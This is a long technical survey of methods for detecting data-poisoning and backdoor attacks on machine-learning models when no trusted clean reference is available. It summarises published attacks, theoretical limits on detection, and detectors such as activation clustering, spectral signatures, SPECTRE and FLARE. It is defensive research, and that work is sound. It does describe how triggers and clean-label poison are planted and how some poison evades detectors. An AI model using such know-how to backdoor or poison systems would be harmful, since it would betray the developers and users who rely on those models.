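# Detecting data-poisoning attacks without a trusted reference model

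## Poisoned training data and the missing reference

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves as the attacker wants. These examples are called poisoned examples, or poison. Many detection methods compare each suspect example with a trusted reference, which is either data that someone has verified as clean or a model trained only on such data. Detection is harder without a trusted reference because the defender has little more than the suspect training set.

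Attackers have tried data poisoning on working systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the recorded cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them.

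### How a classifier learns, and what poison changes

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. A neural network that classifies images passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Each layer computes its activations by multiplying the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adding constants and applying a simple non-linear function. An input's representation is the vector of internal activations that the network computes for it. Researchers usually take this vector from one of the last layers, where the activations reflect what the picture shows more than its individual pixels.

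Training sets the weights. The developer supplies pictures with labels, and the training program looks for the weights Θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training picture, zᵢ is its label, F is the network and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Every example counts equally in the sum. An attacker who controls some of the terms can therefore change which weights make the sum small, without altering the training program. After training, the developer measures accuracy on a validation set, a separate collection of labelled examples.

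In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied photos of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and labelled the altered copies "speed limit". A network can fit both the unaltered and the altered photos by learning to classify stop signs correctly unless they bear a yellow square. A backdoor is a learned behaviour like this one that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, word or property, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the yellow square.

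On ordinary test photos the poisoned network reached an accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer who checked its accuracy would have had little reason to reject it. It classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They assumed a strong attacker, to whom the customer had outsourced the whole training run. Someone who can only slip pictures into a dataset has less control, but the altered photos change the network's behaviour in the same way. In one of their networks, Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons that became active only when the square was present, which gives some reason to look for poison in representations.

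### Kinds of attack

In a backdoor attack, the attacker must poison the training set and later add a trigger to an input. A single-target attack needs no trigger because it aims to make the model misclassify one particular, unaltered input, such as one person's face or one competitor's email.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took a network that already recognised many kinds of image and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target picture and a single poisoned picture added to the 1,800 training pictures. Every attempt succeeded, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 examples, so it could fit almost anything.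 When they retrained all the layers of another network, they needed about 50 poisoned pictures per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Accuracy-degrading attacks, which the taxonomy calls availability poisoning, make the model worse for all its users. In early examples, attackers filled spam with ordinary words so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. As Vassilev and colleagues note, the usual performance measures tend to reveal such an attack because the damage is large and general. Backdoors and single-target attacks barely change those measures, so finding them requires looking beyond the model's average accuracy.

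Attacks also differ in their labels. The stop signs marked "speed limit" are a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. A patient reviewer could find them by comparing each picture with its label. The dogs and fish are a clean-label attack, in which each poisoned picture looks to a person like what its label says. This suits an attacker who can supply pictures but doesn't control the labels, such as one who leaves images on the web for a data-collection program to pick up. Backdoors can also be clean-label, though they then typically need more poison. Human reviewers do poorly against clean-label attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poison that altered the picture and left the label correct.

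"Adversarial example" usually means an input that an attacker alters at test time to fool a finished model, which may have been trained on clean data. In data poisoning, the altered examples are in the training set and change the model itself.

### What a trusted reference is for

Suppose a defender checking the road-sign dataset finds a photo labeled "speed limit" that shows a stop sign with a yellow square on it. The form of the reference determines how the defender can judge the photo.

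A defender who has a model trained only on verified clean data can run each training photo through it and flag the photo when the prediction differs from the label. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the network trained on clean data still classified 81.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as stop signs. If training photos behaved like those test photos, this rule would catch at least four in five of the poisoned ones. It would also flag about one clean photo in ten, because the clean network classified only 90.0% of ordinary photos correctly. The same comparison can work against poisoned photos with correct labels. Shafahi and colleagues observe that a clean model would misclassify their poison, so it would classify a photo of a dog labeled "dog" as a fish.

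If the defender has verified clean data but no such model, the detector can compare each training example with the verified ones. A photo labelled "speed limit" is suspect if its representation lies far from those of all the verified speed-limit signs. Han and colleagues point out that a clean set shows only what normal data are like, so the detector has to treat every deviation as suspicious. This includes correctly labelled but unusual photos, such as one of a speed-limit sign covered in snow.

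A reference can also be a small set of examples, some verified by inspection as clean and others as poisoned. SAGE uses this kind of reference. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, Han and colleagues took 22 verified images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. They computed representations with a network trained on a different dataset. They then scored each remaining image by averaging the values of the 22 verified images (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), giving more weight to those most similar to it, and removed every image that scored 0.5 or more. In the road-sign dataset, the suspect photo would score high if it lay close to other signs that an inspector had already found to have yellow squares.

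Twenty-two images are few compared with what other detectors require, but two of them must be poisoned, and a defender who has those two already knows that an attack took place. In this experiment 1% of the images are poisoned, so someone inspecting images at random would have to check about 200 on average to find two poisoned ones, and would have to recognise them. Han and colleagues expect such examples to come from incident response and expert inspection, which is plausible after an attack has been discovered but less so before.

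### Why the reference is often missing

The most obvious reason is that training datasets have become too large for anyone to check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how they grew from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions collected from the internet. Several such datasets are only lists of web addresses, and control of the content at an address can pass to someone else. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images, and known attacks on uncurated data often need no larger share.

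After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, six adopted integrity checks, which use a cryptographic fingerprint to confirm that a downloaded image is the one the maintainer listed. These checks detect images that were substituted later, but they cannot turn the dataset into a trusted reference, because an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it would pass.

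Inspection also takes a lot of work, which grows in proportion to the number of examples. Among the detectors that Han and colleagues list as relying on verified clean data, some use 100 examples, others use 1,000, and one by default uses a fifth of the training set, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. A quick glance at each image is not enough to catch clean-label poison, and a little poison left in the supposedly clean set can break the detectors that depend on it.

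For a new task, no earlier clean model exists. Training one requires clean data, and the defender does not know whether the data are clean. A model borrowed from elsewhere may also have been trained on poisoned data. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American network on clean photos of Swedish signs, and part of the backdoor survived. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network that was clean before retraining scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

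### Detecting examples, detecting models, training safely

Defences against poisoning have different aims, and some need a reference more than others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, sort the defences by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour reliable examples or limit the effect of the poison. After training, they can test whether the model is poisoned, usually with a small set of clean data.

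Detecting a poisoned model means classifying a whole network as poisoned or clean. That may be all that a customer who downloaded the network can do, but it does not identify the examples that did the damage. It can also take a lot of computation. One method that Vassilev and colleagues describe requires training thousands of models to classify one. Safe training, usually called robust training, leaves the poison in the data and tries to make it harmless, for example by training several models and combining their predictions by vote. Detecting poisoned examples means classifying each training example, so that the developer can remove the bad ones, retrain, and perhaps find out who supplied them. From here on, "detection" refers to this last task. A detector may well first train a network on the suspect data to obtain representations, then discard the network.

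### How to measure a detector

In one of their experiments Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a clean-label, single-target attack and then ran SAGE. These are the average counts over 20 runs, rounded to whole images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 482 | 18 | 500 |
| Clean | 362 | 49,138 | 49,500 |
| Total | 844 | 49,156 | 50,000 |

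The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 500 of 50,000 examples, or 1%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 482 of 500, or 96.4%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 362 of 49,500, or 0.7%.

At an FPR of 0.7%, 362 of the 844 flagged images (43%) were clean, because clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by 99 to 1. At the same TPR and FPR, this proportion rises as poison becomes rarer. Han and colleagues call the 43% the "false-positive rate", which is different from the FPR defined above. Detection papers use the term inconsistently, so it is worth checking the denominator of any reported rate.

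The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trained model does what the attacker intended on the inputs the attacker targets. It doesn't directly measure the detector. For a backdoor, researchers put the trigger on many test images and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's class. A single-target attack either works or fails, so they repeat it with different targets and report the share of successes. In the experiment above, the ASR was 75% without any defence and at most 5% after SAGE had cleaned the data, but accuracy on clean test images also fell from 94.9% to 89.8%.

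EPIC, which uses no verified examples, cut the same attack's success rate to 10%. The 19,405 images it discarded included only 58 of the 500 poisoned ones, for a true positive rate of about 12% and a false positive rate of about 39%. A low attack success rate after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that a detector can tell poisoned examples from clean ones.

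## Why detection needs an assumption about the poison

A detector without a trusted reference has only the training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is not enough to find backdoors in general, no matter how much computation the detector uses. According to the paper, every detector that works relies on some assumption about the poison or the clean data, even if its designers never state it.

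### The indistinguishability argument

A training set might contain 1,000 photos, half of dogs and half of cats, with a tennis ball in 50 of the dog photos and none of the cat photos. A network trained on this set may learn to treat a tennis ball as evidence of a dog, and someone who knows this could hold a ball next to a cat to get the answer "dog".

The set could have come about in two ways. Perhaps the photographer went to a park where people were throwing balls for their dogs. Or perhaps an attacker picked 50 photos of dogs and edited a ball into each, leaving the labels correct. With good enough editing the two sets could be identical, pixel for pixel. The argument then runs as follows:

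1. The defender sees only the dataset, with no record of how the photos got there.
2. The same dataset could have arisen naturally, with the trigger as a genuine feature of the data.
3. A detector that looks only at the dataset must treat identical datasets identically.
4. The right answers differ: the detector should flag nothing in the park photos and all 50 ball photos in the attacker's set.

So no such detector can be right in both cases. Randomness doesn't help, because a detector that flags each ball photo with probability q will, on average, correctly flag a fraction q of them in the attacker's set and wrongly flag the same fraction in the park set. Training more networks on the photos doesn't help either, since both histories lead to the same networks.

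Most of the dispute is about whether the dataset could have arisen naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and left the labels alone. Networks trained on the modified dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a test photo. Khaddaj and colleagues also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger for networks trained on the unpoisoned ImageNet, and they cite earlier work in which antlers were a trigger for "deer" in CIFAR-10. Natural features can therefore act as triggers, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an accidental one in a web dataset.

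Some artificial triggers are hard to explain as accidents, such as a yellow square on dozens of stop signs, all labelled "speed limit". But to call that implausible, the defender needs some idea of what road-sign photos and their labels are normally like, and the photos alone don't supply that. Statisticians have methods with guarantees for finding corrupted data points. The guarantees assume a mathematical form for the clean data, for instance that extreme values are about as rare as in a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

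### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks. Its strength is the difference that one more training example with the feature makes:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the network's average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains k other images with that feature. The margin is the network's score for the labeled class minus its highest score for any other class. The assumption is that the backdoor has a higher s than any other feature shared by the same number of examples.

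The argument for this assumption is that a backdoor has to work. A network trained without poisoned examples should not respond to the trigger as the attacker wants, so g(0) is low. If the attack succeeds with p poisoned examples, g(p) is high. The strength must therefore be large somewhere between 0 and p. But it may not be large at the k where the detector measures it, and a natural feature may be stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the attacker's feature first.

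I think of the reply as a change of target.

In the dog set, the detector would flag the ball photos whether an attacker planted them or they came from the park, because an attacker could exploit the ball either way. Flagging exploitable features is a reasonable aim, but if the photos came from the park, the defender loses 50 clean ones. A dataset with no poison also has a strongest feature, so the detector could flag clean examples there too.

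The detector first measures how training examples affect one another. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set, and recorded every network's margin on every training example. For each example z they then fitted a datamodel, a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from which examples were in the half:

margin on z ≈ Σ wᵢ · (1 if example i was included, 0 if not)

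The weight wᵢ estimates how much including example i raises the margin on z. Datamodels are therefore a form of training-data attribution. Influence functions are another, and they estimate such effects without retraining as many networks.

For each member of a group of examples that share a feature, we subtract the average weight of the examples outside the group from the average weight of those inside it. The feature's strength is the average of these differences over the group. If each ball photo raises the margin on other ball photos by 0.05 on average, and each of the remaining 950 photos raises it by 0.002, the ball's strength is 0.048. Fifty photos of dogs on grass would score much lower, because training on one more of them would barely raise the margin on the others.

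The remaining task is to find the group whose members support one another most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the backdoor is stronger than every rival by a large enough gap, relative to the datamodels' error, and if the defender knows how many poisoned examples there are. But the search is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and a commercial solver needed several days even for a simplified version. They therefore approximated it:

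1. Start from a random group of a fixed size.
2. Make the single swap between group and non-group that most improves the total, and repeat until no swap helps.
3. Do this 1,000 times for each of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 examples.
4. Score each example by how often it ends up in a final group, counting small groups more heavily.
5. Remove the highest-scoring 10% and retrain.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, object that the guarantee applies only to the exact search, which takes far too long to run. The detector that Khaddaj and colleagues tested has no such guarantee.

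They tested it in eight experiments on CIFAR-10. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUROC | ASR without defence | ASR after removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 1.2% |
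| Dirty-label | 5% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, trigger and other changes | 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, trigger and other changes | 5% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 3.4% |

Accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The detector was less accurate than the attack success rates make it look. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, only 750 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images the detector removed were clean. In the third experiment, the attack almost stopped working even though the AUROC was only 74.4%.

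The second experiment in the table went wrong at first. The dataset had 2,500 poisoned images, so each random half contained about 1,250, and one more made no difference to the network. The backdoor's measured strength was therefore close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues checked the strength estimates against the true list of poisoned images, they got an AUROC of 60.9%. This rose to 99.3% when they trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half. For this experiment they also removed 20% of the images instead of 10%. A defender without the list could not have diagnosed the problem this way, and would have had to try several subset sizes without knowing which result to believe.

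The method also requires a lot of computation. Training the 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 data-centre graphics processors, even with a dataset of small images and a network that trains in 40 seconds.

### What the theorems prove

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. In their setting, a classifier has two classes, and the attacker adds a trigger to examples of one class and labels them as the other. They assume that the trigger does not change an example's true class, that some classifier available to the learner labels all normal data correctly, and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors.

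Their answer depends on what they call memorization capacity, which is the number of separate sets of inputs outside the normal data that a classifier could label in any way while still labeling the normal data correctly. A backdoor attack exists if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is at least one, and none can succeed if it is zero. For example, suppose a linear classifier takes d numbers as input but real data vary in only s independent directions. The other d − s directions are free for triggers, so the capacity is at least d − s. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the number of clean ones, so the poisoning rate can be tiny in a large dataset.

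Manoj and Blum then prove that a learner can detect such an attack through adversarial training, which counts an example as an error if any allowed trigger would make the classifier misclassify it. Suppose the allowed triggers include adding a tennis ball, and the attacker has labelled photos of cats with balls "dog". When someone adds a ball to a clean cat photo, the network must answer "cat" to be robust but "dog" to fit the poison. With enough poison, no classifier can do both, so the error stays high and the learner rejects the dataset. With little poison, the learner may instead obtain a classifier that resists the trigger.

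The theorem holds if the learner knows which triggers are possible, can find the classifier with the lowest robust error, and has enough data for that error to carry over to new examples. A rejection shows that the dataset contains poison but does not identify the poisoned examples. In a trial on handwritten digits, the robust training error rose with the share of poison.

Under similar conditions, Manoj and Blum show that filtering and robust training are nearly equivalent. If at most a third of the data are poisoned, a filter that keeps at least 90% of the clean examples and leaves a set with low robust error yields a robust classifier. Conversely, a learner that tolerates twice the actual poisoning rate yields a filter if that rate is at most one sixth. The filter may leave behind poison that does no harm. The amount of data needed is comparable in both directions, but the computation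 is comparable only if the learner can minimise the robust error efficiently.

Huang and colleagues cite this equivalence as holding "under mild assumptions". Assuming that the possible triggers are known is mild if they are all tiny changes to pixel values, but strong if the trigger can be any object. The result also does not cover clean-label poison.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a more general limit. In their setting, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a share γ of the training examples with draws from a poisoned distribution, and the detector must say whether this happened. They compare four detectors, each with more information than the one before:

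- one with the trained model and some clean examples;
- one with the training set itself and some clean examples;
- one with the training set and complete knowledge of the clean distribution;
- one that also knows the poisoned distribution.

Their impossibility theorem covers all but the last. It allows any pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by no more than a small amount β. If β is above zero and the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some pair on which it does no better than guessing. The proof lets the attacker draw poison from a small random selection of the possible examples, so each poisoned example looks clean on its own. Only repeated examples could reveal the attack, and they almost never occur when the number of possible examples is large enough.

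When the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. With β at 0.001 and an allowed error of 10%, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, would need at least 10^3697. The limit disappears if clean and poisoned data never overlap, because a detector that knows the clean distribution can then recognise an example that could not have come from it.

A second theorem gives a condition under which detection is possible. The detector counts how often each possible example occurs and compares the counts with the clean distribution. About 33,000 training examples are enough to keep the error under 10% when the poisoning rate is 10%, β is 0.1 and there are only ten possible examples, far fewer than the number of possible photographs.

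The third theorem gives the condition under which a defender with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who knows the poisoned distribution. This is possible if and only if some method can learn, from clean examples alone, to recognise data from any other allowed distribution nearly as well as possible.

A detector that flagged exactly the poisoned examples would also show whether the dataset was poisoned, so the impossibility theorem rules out perfect detection of individual examples too. The theorem is stronger than Khaddaj and colleagues' argument in one respect, because it applies even to a defender with a perfect reference for clean data. But it is a worst-case result. The clean data in the proof are spread evenly over all possible inputs, as if most images were random noise, and the poison does not have to produce a working backdoor. Pichler and colleagues add a small two-dimensional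 example in which a working attack evades a particular detector, and they say that their theorem doesn't rule out detection in specific settings. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) still lists provably undetectable triggers as an open problem.

Esfandiari and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that any effective poisoning can be detected. Unlike Pichler and colleagues, they require the poison to work, and they promise only a better-than-chance answer. They also assume that the data source was clean at some earlier point. That earlier data is a trusted reference, so their claim does not show that poisoning can be detected without one.

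### Provenance and meaning

One objection is that real defenders always have more information than the dataset. In the dog photo example, the defender may know that one new account uploaded all 50 ball photos on the same night. The defender also knows what a dog is, so they know that a tennis ball is not part of one.

Both kinds of knowledge can separate the two histories, but each is another form of reference. An upload record helps only if the defender trusts it and knows what normal uploads look like. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that provenance checks miss insiders and people who use stolen or faked credentials. Carlini and colleagues showed that a web address can also change hands after a dataset's maintainer has listed it.

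Knowledge of what the data means also comes from outside the dataset, either from a person's experience or from a model trained on other data. A defender can use it to spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". It helps less with the cats in hats, because every photo does show a cat. The defender could still remove those photos on the grounds that hats have nothing to do with cats, but that rule would also remove genuine photos of cats in hats.

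Examples of the trigger in use can also serve as a reference. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot install a trigger rule that is much harder to reconstruct than to install. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some with the trigger and some without, can rerun the attacker's training procedure and learn the same rule. Kaneko treats reconstructing the rule as a separate problem from detecting a backdoor.

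The objection does show that a reference can be partial. A defender who trusts some upload records, or can rule out some labels, has fewer possible histories to tell apart. To distinguish those that remain, the defender still needs an assumption about the poison.

### The assumptions available

Many detectors assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in a network's representations. Huang and colleagues, for instance, look for examples with unusually few close neighbours. The assumption can fail even against ordinary attacks. In the first experiment in the table above, Khaddaj and colleagues also ran three detectors of this kind, and attack success rates were still between 73.8% and 88.3% afterwards. Attackers who know a defender relies on this separation have also designed poison that avoids it.

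Other detectors assume that a network learns poison differently from clean data. Anti-backdoor learning flags the examples with the lowest loss during training because it assumes that a network learns a trigger quickly. Iterative trimmed loss minimization instead treats low-loss examples as clean and keeps them. These two assumptions can't both hold for the same poison at the same stage of training. The strongest-feature assumption also concerns learning, but it depends on groups of examples, so a lone poisoned example could escape detection.

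A third possible assumption is that training on poison does not improve performance on clean data, and vice versa. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) builds a detector on this idea. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested it in eight experiments, it cut the attack success rate below 1% in six, slightly better than their own datamodel detector. In the other two, which used clean-label attacks that added only a trigger, it left success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%, against 3.6% and 3.4% for the datamodel detector. A correctly labelled photo of a dog with a trigger in the corner can still help a network learn to recognise dogs, so this kind of poison can be compatible with clean data.

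## Looking for poison in a network's representations

A network trained on the poisoned road-sign dataset classifies both an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". It classifies the first by the look of a speed-limit sign, but the second by the combination of a stop sign and a yellow square. Several detectors rely on this difference also appearing in the network's representations. The separability assumption is that a network trained on the suspect data represents the poisoned and clean members of one class differently. If it holds, a defender can look for the poison without a trusted reference and without knowing the trigger.

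### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed what they believed to be the first method for finding backdoor poison without verified data. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
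3. Take one class at a time and compress each representation to ten numbers, because distances between very long vectors say little about which examples are alike.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the examples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The fifth step is needed because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of deciding whether either cluster is poisoned. The one that takes the least computation is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A defender who assumes that at most 15% of a class is poisoned can therefore flag any cluster that contains 15% of the class or less.

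Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so no threshold separated them all. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a clean dataset if one is available, but the method would then rely on a trusted reference again.

The most reliable option was exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed examples. The new network mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, but it mostly assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from, because it has not learned the trigger. The score is the number of examples that keep their label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most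 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, but the check requires another training run.

On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean when 10% of each class was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came from what the network had learned. The method made no errors on American traffic signs or on a set of film reviews. To test whether variety within a class would cause errors, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. The clustering still separated poisoned images from clean ones, rather than one digit from another, with 99.9% accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a network must learn the differences between classes but does not need to learn the differences within a class.

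### Spectral signatures

Activation clustering works only if the poison makes up most of one cluster. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. They also train a network on all the data and take one class at a time. They subtract the class's mean representation R̄ from each representation R(xᵢ) and find v, the top singular vector of the results. This is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, along which the centred representations vary most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

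τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class and retrains the network from scratch. The number to remove per class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks possible.

A group of poisoned examples with a different mean stretches the class in the direction of that difference. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned car images to the cat class of CIFAR-10, the top singular value, which measures the spread along the direction of greatest variation, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The signal was too weak to detect in the raw pixels, but training tends to amplify it because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the attacker's label.

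The main results cover eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each tried with 250 and with 500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 clean ones in a class. With 500, the method missed at most seven poisoned images. With 250, it missed none in the four experiments where the attack success rate was above 97%, but it missed 24 where the rate was 83.3% and 57 where it was 74.2%. This fits the assumption that a network represents poisoned images differently from clean ones, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger is less likely to do so. In the worst case, the attack success rate after retraining was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

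The defender does not know which class is poisoned, so the algorithm removes images from all ten. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each class. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean, which is a false positive rate of about 7%. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

Tran and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let p be the poisoned share of the class, σ² a limit on the variance of both groups in every direction, and Δ the distance between their means. The top singular vector separates the groups almost completely if:

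Δ² ≥ 6σ² / p

With 5% poison and σ² = 1, the theorem guarantees that the method works only if the means are at least 11 standard deviations apart. With a smaller gap, the method can still work, but it can also pick the wrong direction.

### Rescaling by the clean data

Suppose that each representation has only two numbers. On the first axis, clean examples have a variance of 1, and the poison, which is 5% of the class, has the same variance but a mean shifted by 4. On the second axis, both groups have the same mean and a variance of 9. The total variance on the first axis is the variance within the groups plus the variance caused by the gap between their means:

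1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76

Since 9 is more than 1.76, the plain spectral method chooses the second axis, where poisoned and clean examples look the same. Removing the 7.5% of examples with the highest scores would then catch about 7.5% of the poison, no better than removing examples at random.

Dividing each axis by the standard deviation of the clean data corrects this. The variance on the second axis falls from 9 to 1 and the variance on the first stays at 1.76, so the method now selects the first axis. If both groups follow bell curves, discarding the top 7.5% of examples removes about 94% of the poison and 3% of the clean examples.

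The defender doesn't have the clean data separately, and dividing by the standard deviation of all the data would give both axes a variance of 1 and erase the signal. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the mixed data to estimate the clean examples' mean and covariance, which describes the variance on each axis and how the axes vary together. Its estimator is robust, meaning it is designed so that a small share of corrupted points cannot shift the result much. SPECTRE then rescales all the representations so that the clean data have roughly the same variance in every direction.

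The estimator has a proven guarantee if the clean data follow a bell curve in every direction and there are enough clean samples. The number needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations in the CIFAR-10 experiments have 4,096 dimensions, whose square is about 17 million, but each class has only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the k directions in which the data vary most. Too small a k may discard the direction that separates the poison, as k = 1 would in the two-axis example, and too large a k makes the estimate unreliable. Hayase and colleagues show a case where k = 60 fails completely. They use a separate algorithm to choose k.

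SPECTRE also changes the score to a weighted sum over all directions, with more weight on those with more remaining variance. It uses all directions because the poison may stand out in one or in several after rescaling. In the two-axis example, the first axis would get about 98% of the weight. In a test with 500 poisoned images, this score missed none, while the squared projection on the top direction missed 118.

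Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the plain spectral method against an attack triggered by a single coloured pixel. With 125 poisoned images, the attack worked 63% of the time without a defence. The plain method removed the backdoor when there were at least 512 poisoned images but failed between 64 and 256. In that range it removed clean images instead, and the attack then worked more often than with no defence. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every level they tried. Tran and colleagues had usually found most of the poison with 250 images, so the number of poisoned images the plain method needs seems to depend on the trigger and the network.

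SPECTRE still needs the defender to estimate how much poison there is, and it first has to identify the poisoned class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later tested it on small synthetic training sets condensed from larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison in some of them, but on sets made from the image benchmark STL10 its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though it searched only the poisoned class. Researchers have also applied the spectral method to models of program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

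### Combining several layers

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE each use representations from one layer. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that no single layer separates poisoned from clean images in every attack. In one attack, the two groups were distinct in the early and middle layers but mixed in the deeper ones. In another, they were hard to tell apart in most layers.

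Their detector, also called FLARE, combines all the hidden layers and needs no clean examples. It works on image networks whose layers produce feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. The steps are:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Convert every activation to a common scale on which very high and very low values both come out near zero. For this FLARE uses the mean and variance that the network already stores for each feature map.
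3. For each image, keep the most unusual activation in each feature map and join these values across all hidden layers into one vector.
4. Compress the vectors with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
5. Group the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and records how they break up as it demands higher density.
6. If the larger of the two main clusters breaks up too easily, leave out the last hidden layer and repeat steps 4 and 5, removing one more layer each time until that cluster is stable.
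7. Flag the more stable of the two main clusters as poison.

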